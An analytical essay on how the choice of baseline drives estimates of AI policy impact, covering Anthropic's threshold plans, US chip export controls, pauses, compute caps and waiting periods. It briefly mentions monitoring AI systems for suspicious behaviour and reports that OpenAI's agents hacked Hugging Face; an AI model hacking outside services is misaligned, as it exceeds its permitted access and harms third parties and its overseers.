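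Even if 10 is the wrong number, Cotra is right that speeding up researchers differs greatly from speeding up overall progress. In the same model, doubling every researcher's speed raises overall progress by only about 20%. A company that set its warning threshold at doubled productivity would therefore reach it long before one that set it at doubled progress.

### What depends on the verdict

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. At least one independent expert would review its reports on this work.

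None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Its conditional promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold. Anthropic does not put Mythos 5.2 in that class, so for now the promises depend on whether it will "imminently" develop a model that belongs there. They also depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are. Even if Anthropic settled the argument about the baseline and accepted that AI has doubled the pace of its research, it might still have no obligation to delay.

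## How much computing power would China have without US chip export controls?

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese companies have less compute than they would otherwise. It is hard to estimate how much less they have, partly because their actual compute is also uncertain. Some chips are smuggled into China and those sales aren't reported, so nobody knows how many AI chips the country has.

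### How the rules changed

The first rules banned sales to China of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and anything as capable, and restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and its successor, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the US restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. In December 2024 the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

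Since then, both the US and Chinese governments have at times restricted sales. The US stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed this in July, but China then restricted imports, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had shipped none to Chinese customers in its latest quarter. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales, and according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, the rule followed on 13 January 2026. Six months later, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China let in the first deliveries in August, case by case. Each buyer had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under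 case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter. It stopped shipping them in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a US licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more compute than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

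### Compared with which world?

People who say the controls worked are usually comparing the actual world with one in which the US never imposed them. Critics who say the controls failed often point to smuggled chips, so their baseline is a world in which the US enforced the same rules perfectly. Both can be right, since controls that don't stop all smuggling may still deny China a lot of chips.

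A third possible baseline is that the US kept the October 2022 rules but never tightened them. China could then have gone on buying H800s, which compute as fast as H100s but transfer data between chips more slowly, and probably later chips with the same limitation. China would have had nearly as many foreign chips as with no controls. The October 2023 revision therefore probably accounts for most of the chips that the controls kept China from buying.

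The fourth comparison, with a world where the US allows sales from now on, is the one that matters to an official deciding on a licence. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more compute that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

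Actual sales of $2.4 billion equal 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 per chip, less than 3% of McGuire's three million. IFP had expected Chinese companies to want H200s in large numbers, and McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But Beijing kept most of the H200s out as well. Even Nvidia could not predict sales one quarter ahead, since its August forecast for the third quarter included no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

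Beijing's refusals matter only for some baselines. If China would have turned the chips away anyway, an American ban on H200s in 2026 would have denied it little. But China may have refused them partly because earlier controls had led it to avoid relying on American suppliers. So an analyst whose baseline has no controls at all can't assume that Beijing would still have refused chips.

An estimate of the controls' impact also needs to state which outcome it measures. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, assesses the controls by China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. The controls could limit China's chipmaking without holding back its models, for instance if Chinese developers rent chips that China can't make. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,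 argues that the outcome that matters is the gap in AI compute. That seems right for AI safety, at least as a first step, because developers need compute to build dangerous systems.

### What China has now

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria added up China's supply from each source, apparently up to the end of 2025.

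| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives China just over 5%, mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips and counts only chips owned by Chinese companies. Someone could quote the 5% to show that the controls are working or the 14% to show that they are leaking.

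Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but Corvino warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The H100-equivalent is a crude unit. By this measure, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is answering users, and it may be better than an H100 for that work. A ban on H20s therefore deprives China of more useful computing power than a count in H100-equivalents would show.

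Smuggling is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 went missing or were diverted. It had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and considered values from 10% to 80%. It also separately estimated the total from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia (*Geopolitics of AI*).

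A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate how far smuggling made up for the US ban on H20 sales. Those sales had averaged roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter when the ban began in April 2025. The Financial Times counted more than $1 billion of chips smuggled in over the next three months or so, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the ban removed. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that smugglers were already bringing in 40,000 a quarter before the ban, so most of those chips might have come anyway.

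Rented chips abroad may not be as useful as chips in China. Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad. A reader replied that delay is not much of a barrier, and that China's own restrictions on exporting user data probably matter more. If the reader is right, the controls left open a legal route to more than a third of China's compute until November 2026.

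### Chinese chips with and without foreign tools

McGuire's most quoted figures put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These come from a scenario he called very aggressive, in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. In his main scenario, Huawei made half as many, and its computing power was under 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1% by 2027.

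The scenario for 2025 turned out to be realistic. Epoch AI's study of Huawei, updated in September 2026, also estimates that the company made 800,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

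Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so the gap between the two companies does not measure the controls' counterfactual impact. Huawei's share can also fall while its output doubles, if Nvidia's output grows faster. McGuire concludes from the gap that the controls are working, but to credit the controls, an analyst has to show how they hold Huawei back.

Epoch AI reports that SMIC, which manufactures most of China's advanced chips, can't buy the best machines for printing circuits, so Taiwan's TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this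 year.

Its figures for 2028 allow a rough estimate of what Huawei could do without these limits. Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power will be about 100 times Huawei's.

| What Huawei can get in 2028 | Output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Chinese tools and memory only | 1% |
| Twice the transistor density | 2% |
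| As much memory as Nvidia | 11% |
| Both | 22% |

The last two rows are generous to Huawei, because it would have to outbid other customers for globally scarce memory and SMIC would need years to master new machines. Still, the table suggests that the controls on memory and tools may eventually matter more than the ban on selling finished chips. These controls had less effect on China's stock of compute at the end of 2025, because Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory and had used a shell company to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC.

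### A low and a high case

These parts are enough to roughly calculate how much compute China would have had at the end of 2025 if the US had never introduced the controls of October 2022 and later. The calculation assumes that earlier restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, stay in place.

The calculation starts with how many chips Nvidia could have sold. McGuire cites 4.5 million for 2025, 80% of them from the newer Blackwell generation, and half as many for 2024. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and every other chip counts as one, Nvidia made about 12 million H100-equivalents in the two years. Before the controls, 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue came from China. The high case assumes that Chinese companies would have bought 25% of the 12 million, or 3 million.

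The low case assumes 15%, or 1.8 million, because American companies have since greatly increased their spending. McGuire reports that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes this gap mainly to China's lack of chips. If he is right, 15% is too low, but it may be realistic if Chinese companies also lacked money or paying customers.

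Both cases add the 0.2 million that China bought before the rules tightened in October 2023, and assume that half of the renting abroad was a way around the controls and would not have happened without them. The low case assumes that half of China's own chips found buyers only because Nvidia's were unavailable, while the high case assumes that China would have made just as many without the controls because of Beijing's subsidies and purchasing rules.

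| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Actual | No controls, low case | No controls, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.95 | 4.6 |

The controls reduced China's compute by about 4% in the low case and 38% in the high case. Most of the difference comes from the assumed share of Nvidia's output that China would have bought.

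The low estimate depends heavily on China's actual total, which is very uncertain. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises that total to about 3.05 million, more than China would have had without controls in the low case. The controls would then have slightly increased China's compute. This is possible only because the low case assumes that the controls caused half of China's chip production, which seems implausible in so short a time. The true reduction is probably nearer the middle of the range than the bottom.

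If enforcement had stopped all chip smuggling, China would have had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If it had also stopped Huawei from illegally obtaining processors from TSMC, and Huawei could not have made any of its recent chips without them, the total would have been about 1.7 million, though some of the lost demand would have moved to rented chips. China's actual compute is 4–38% lower than it would have been with no controls, and roughly 20–70% higher than with perfectly enforced controls.

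Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. In the high case, they would have to get about 1.6 times as much out of each chip to make up for the missing ones. According to Epoch AI, a shortage of compute gives Chinese developers a strong incentive to tune their software to the hardware. But some of those improvements would have come anyway, because American companies want to save compute too. Any improvements that Chinese developers publish also help their competitors. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the improvement scarcity caused. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency, still calls access to compute its biggest constraint, so its efficiency gains have evidently not removed the shortage.

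### What a comparison group can measure

Economists' statistical studies of export controls have mainly measured the effects on companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with suppliers that had no such customers. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover. They also lost about $130 billion in market value.

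The first finding matters for estimates of Chinese compute because if suppliers cut off more customers than the law requires, an analyst who counts only the banned sales will underestimate the controls' effect. But the study covers export controls in general, and the losses measure investors' expectations, not how many chips China went without. The comparison could also exaggerate the harm if unaffected suppliers took over some of the lost business.

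No similar comparison group exists for China's compute. A researcher could try synthetic control, which would approximate China with a weighted mix of other countries, but no other country has both a large AI industry and a government determined to make its own chips.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls argue that any reduction will be temporary. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that a shortage of American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively, weakening American leadership. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The controls could plausibly speed up Chinese chip development,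 because developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to use Huawei's chips, find the faults in its software and help to fix them. Huawei then gets customers and experience that it would otherwise have had to win in competition with Nvidia's better chips.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) makes this argument about the present controls, and CSIS notes that chip self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy before the US restricted the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. IFP adds that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, by requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips.

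These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a policy can predate the controls and still have gained money and urgency from them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* calls the drive long-standing but finds that the controls "clearly accelerated" it. The dispute is over how much of China's current effort would have happened without the controls, and citing an old policy document doesn't settle that.

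When the US allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 in 2025 and 2026, China kept most of them out. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. This is a good reason to doubt that selling chips now would slow China's chipmakers. But it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would have been as determined to build that demand if the US had never cut off its chip supply.

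A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but a ban on chipmaking tools and memory makes it harder for them to meet that demand. Brookings's argument applies mainly to the ban on finished chips. For the controls as a whole to have brought self-sufficiency closer, the extra demand and state support would have to outweigh the lost access to tools and memory, and Epoch AI's projections for Huawei make that look unlikely before 2030. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder gave Xi Jinping a more hopeful account in February 2025, saying he was leading a network of companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. That target covers the whole semiconductor supply chain, so China could reach it and still make few advanced AI chips.

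*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that the answer depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a temporary shortage may last long enough to matter. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient, and the controls may have hastened this.

Many of those involved in this dispute have a stake in it. Nvidia and the makers of chip equipment lose sales under the controls. American AI companies benefit because the controls hold back their Chinese competitors and leave them more of the scarce chips. Huawei gains a protected market, and its founder has reason to sound confident in front of the official who decides on its support. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls he defends.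 These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer claims that come with production figures over claims about what the Chinese government secretly wants.

### Does less Chinese compute make a catastrophe less likely?

An analyst who has estimated how many chips export controls deny China needs a second baseline to estimate how much the controls reduce risk. This baseline describes how far the US and China would have raced each other or cooperated without the controls.

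The controls could reduce risk by giving American developers a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety. They could also increase risk if China concludes that the US wants to hold it back and becomes less willing to agree on limits. Or they could make an agreement more likely, because the US would have something valuable to offer in return. People can disagree about which of these effects is largest even if they agree on exactly how many chips China has lost.

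An example with invented figures shows how the result can change sign. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the US and China reach an agreement. If they don't, it is 8% with a long US lead and 10% with a close race. Without export controls, there is a 20% chance of an agreement and, otherwise, a 30% chance of a long US lead. The overall risk without controls is then about 8.5%.

Suppose the controls raise the chance of a long lead from 30% to 60%. If the chance of an agreement stays at 20%, the risk falls to about 8.0%. If the chance of an agreement drops to 5%, the risk rises to about 8.6%. The controls reduce risk only if that chance stays above roughly 7%.

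The 8% in this example also assumes that American companies would use a long lead to be more careful. Anthropic has promised to delay while it has a significant lead over all its competitors, but restricting chip sales to China does not put it further ahead of OpenAI or Google.

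## How much time would a pause, a compute limit or a waiting period gain?

A pause, a limit on training compute or a compulsory wait is meant to delay dangerous AI, whoever builds it, whereas export controls are meant to keep one country behind another. The measure of success for a pause or similar limit is therefore the net delay, which is how much later anyone first reaches a given capability because of the policy. The net delay is often much shorter than the pause itself, because other developers carry on or progress speeds up afterwards.

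### Pausing alone and pausing together

Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability at the start of 2028, and its closest rival six months later. If the leader pauses for all of 2027, it gets there at the start of 2029. But the rival still gets there in mid-2028, so the net delay is six months, not twelve. A two-year pause would gain no more. Unless the rival reacts, a pause by the leader alone gains the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

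The rival would probably react. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If that delayed the rival by three months, the net delay would be nine months. If the leader's customers and staff instead moved to the rival and sped it up by two months, the net delay would be four months.

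If everyone pauses for twelve months and then resumes at the old pace, every capability is delayed by twelve months, but the delay is shorter if progress is faster after the pause. In the table's scenarios, progress runs at twice the old pace after the pause until developers have made up half or all of the lost progress.

| How far away the capability was when the pause began | Net delay with no catch-up | Half the ground made up | All the ground made up |
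|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |

A pause that begins shortly before developers would reach a dangerous capability delays that capability by most of the pause's length, even if developers later catch up completely. A pause that begins two years before that point may gain no time, because developers could catch up before they reach the capability.

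A joint pause also depends on each developer knowing that the others have stopped. In an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that learn of each other's decisions too slowly may race forever, because none wants to be the first to stop. If they learn quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but they continue past the safe level for roughly as long as detection takes. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, which has dropped its own implied promise to pause, said in June 2026 that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

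### Would progress jump after a pause?

The fear that developers would catch up is called the compute-overhang argument. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains it using the example of a worldwide five-year ban on AI progress. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so as soon as it ended, developers could train models with far more compute than before. Capabilities might then jump, leaving people less time to study each new level of AI before the next.

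The size of the overhang would depend on what the pause forbids. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown 5-fold a year. If companies spent the same amount on a training run after a one-year pause as before it, they could use 1.49 times as much compute. That is about a quarter of a normal year's growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.49 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.25). If capabilities depended only on the logarithm of training compute, a twelve-month pause would still gain about nine months.

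But companies might keep buying chips during the pause to serve their customers, and could then have the full 5-fold increase available when it ended. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project suggests would have this problem, because it would require companies to use all their compute for outside customers. A pause that also stopped new data centres would leave a smaller overhang but cost much more.

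The argument also assumes that governments would lift the restrictions all at once, and that developers could quickly turn spare chips into better models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies the second assumption as a main source of disagreement, because it affects whether a lab would catch up after a pause with where it would have been, or only resume its old rate of progress. Governments could reduce the jump by raising a limit in steps.

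Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but there may since have been one in AI. If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and was catching up in 2026, part of the catch-up came from a compute overhang. The comparison with a pause is imperfect because OpenAI kept doing research and its competitors never stopped training.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that racing ahead to avoid an overhang would be suicidal, because alignment is so far from solved. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies more moderately that a pause delays AI directly and causes a jump only indirectly, so those who think the jump matters more should have to show why. The same post grants that steady progress might be better than a long halt and a sudden leap, because it gives researchers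 more time with powerful models. This is the strongest point in favour of the overhang argument, but it concerns how useful the time is, and a pause could make the time less useful while still producing a long net delay.

### How a compute limit wears out

A limit on training compute restricts capabilities less and less as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years the limit permits what once took g^t times as much compute. The time until it permits what once took ten times as much is

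log 10 ÷ log g,

or about 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year and one year if it improves 10-fold.

The value of g is very uncertain. A widely used older estimate was 3-fold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A researcher writing for Epoch AI now guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a median of about 10-fold but calls the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold.

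To turn these rates into a net delay, suppose a treaty caps training compute at the amount used in today's largest run, and a dangerous capability would take 100 times that much with today's methods. Without the treaty, training compute would keep growing fivefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Danger arrives without the limit | Danger arrives with the limit | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
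| 2-fold | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 4 months |

The longest net delay is about 14 times the shortest, even though the treaty is the same in every row. Analysts who still use the 3-fold estimate would attribute three times as much delay to the treaty as they would using Epoch AI's best guess.

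The calculation also assumes that the limit doesn't affect efficiency, but it might. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If developers can't train larger models, they may gain less from such changes. However, the experiments behind this finding were far smaller than a modern training run, and Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, which developers could keep improving under a limit.

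Governments could also restrict research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres, tracks new chip production and restricts research that would make the threshold less effective. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. In the example above, if the treaty cut the efficiency gain from 10-fold to 3-fold a year, the net delay would rise from ten months to three years. But inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research than to count chips, and harder still once AI systems can do the research.

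Legal compute thresholds also weaken as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^25 model from 2024 with 10^23 operations. With a 3-fold annual gain, it would take about 10^24. To keep covering models of the same capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by g every year.

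Meanwhile, as training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold. The law may therefore seem to be getting stricter if judged by the number of models it covers, even as models as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2024 fall outside it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting limits partly by pretraining loss instead of compute. As Kaplan describes it, labs would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. More efficient pretraining wouldn't weaken such a limit, because the limit would apply at the same loss however little compute a lab used to reach it. But the limit wouldn't restrict gains from reinforcement learning.

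### A wait before using a new model

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

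A single 60-day wait sets a company back by less than 60 days, since its researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, they do in 60 days what would otherwise have taken 50, and lose 10 days. If it would make research three times as fast, they lose 40. The wait therefore matters most if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Losses also add up over successive models, so the total can exceed 60 days.

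Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are two weeks and four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The two analyses agree fairly well, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

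Both also measure the effect of a wait that applies throughout the acceleration. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day wait would cover every small improvement to a model. If only Anthropic waits and a competitor is level with it, the net delay is zero.

Delaying training while research continues could set companies back even less. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay to a pretraining run slows progress by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Limiting the compute for research would have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities at 15% would gain about a year if the cap began in January 2027. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), such caps slow progress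 immediately, while waiting periods have more effect later.

### What each proposal assumes would happen otherwise

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 the default trajectory had changed, which changed the case for slowing down. Amodei now thought that AI was advancing drastically faster and that current models were an excellent source of evidence.

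The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they didn't ask for a slowdown now. The signers assume that competition would otherwise stop any company or country from slowing down by itself.

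Tools for slowing AI down gain time only if somebody uses them. If there is a 20% chance that governments will want to slow AI down, and the tools would let them gain twelve months instead of three, the tools add an expected 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 months of delay. They add less if governments would have developed them anyway. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories Ball knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That is a slowdown only relative to a default in which AI research speeds up even more.

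In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project assumes that the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The agreement itself produces a net delay of ten years, but a campaign that raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point would gain about five weeks in expectation.

Many opponents of a pause expect China to take the lead. If China is three months behind and the US pauses alone for twelve months, the net delay is three months and China ends up nine months ahead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position, but is more open to adjusting the speed of development. Whether the US could do even that without falling behind depends on how fast China would move. Brookings says China's best models trail America's by several months or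 more.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American lead is in compute, at about nine to one. A leading US lab has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, the US lab could slow its research by almost half without losing its lead. That would no longer hold if export controls collapsed, or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

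Parrack adds that AI development would face interruptions even without a deliberate slowdown. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it would delay American companies less than it appears to, and so would also gain less time.

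| Proposal or position | Assumed default | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Competition prevents any slowdown | None until governments use the tools |
| Amodei's waiting period | AI increasingly speeds up its own development | About 2 to 5 months |
| Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute | The same | About a year |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2030 | Ten years, if the US and China agree |
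| Barnett's treaty | Efficiency improves 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Perhaps only months without research restrictions |
| Opponents of a US pause | China carries on and takes the lead | At most the US lead |

### What is the extra time worth?

If AI research now runs at twice its old pace, as Cotra thinks it does at Anthropic, a three-month delay postpones as much progress as a six-month delay would once have. But a parliament that needs a year to pass a law still gains only three months. Safety researchers may get more than three months' worth of work done in that time if AI speeds up their work too.

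The benefit also depends on how close the safety work is to completion. If a safeguard needs another twelve months of work and the danger will arrive in ten, a three-month delay lets the team finish in time. If the safeguard needs three more years, the same delay may achieve very little, and if it needs six months, the delay is unnecessary. This is one reason Amodei and Lifland disagree. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

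The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the acceleration, when AI systems are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research. A fixed cap on research compute would gain most of its time earlier, but companies could use the freed compute for safety. In an example from Larsen and Dean, moving compute away from capabilities raises the share for other research from 4% to 11%. If all of that other research were on safety and the danger were a year away, a one-year delay alone would double the compute used for safety before the danger arrived. With the larger share as well, the total would be 5.5 times what it would be with no delay and a 4% share.

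The harm from delay also depends on the baseline. IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits that a slowdown might postpone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects to treating a world without superintelligence as a "risk-free baseline", because 170,000 people die in it every day. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million avoidable deaths. If only people alive today count, delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points a year to save more lives than it lost. By this measure, a year's delay is easily justified if a year of alignment research is expected to cut the risk by several points, but not if the whole risk is only 0.05%.

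## Are baselines chosen in ways that exaggerate impact?

Many of the people who estimate the impact of AI safety measures also run, fund or campaign for them, or lose money because of them. This gives them a motive to choose a convenient baseline, but it doesn't show that they did. To find out, someone has to rebuild the baseline afterwards from independent data and compare it with the original. Hardly anyone has done this for AI safety. Researchers have done it most thoroughly for forest carbon credits, because satellites record forest loss both inside and outside the protected areas.

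### How much forest would have disappeared?

Companies buy carbon credits to offset their emissions. REDD+ projects (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) earn credits by protecting forest that people would otherwise have cleared. The developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, usually by extrapolating from past deforestation in a wider "reference region". The project earns credits for the predicted loss minus the actual loss, so a higher prediction means more credits to sell.

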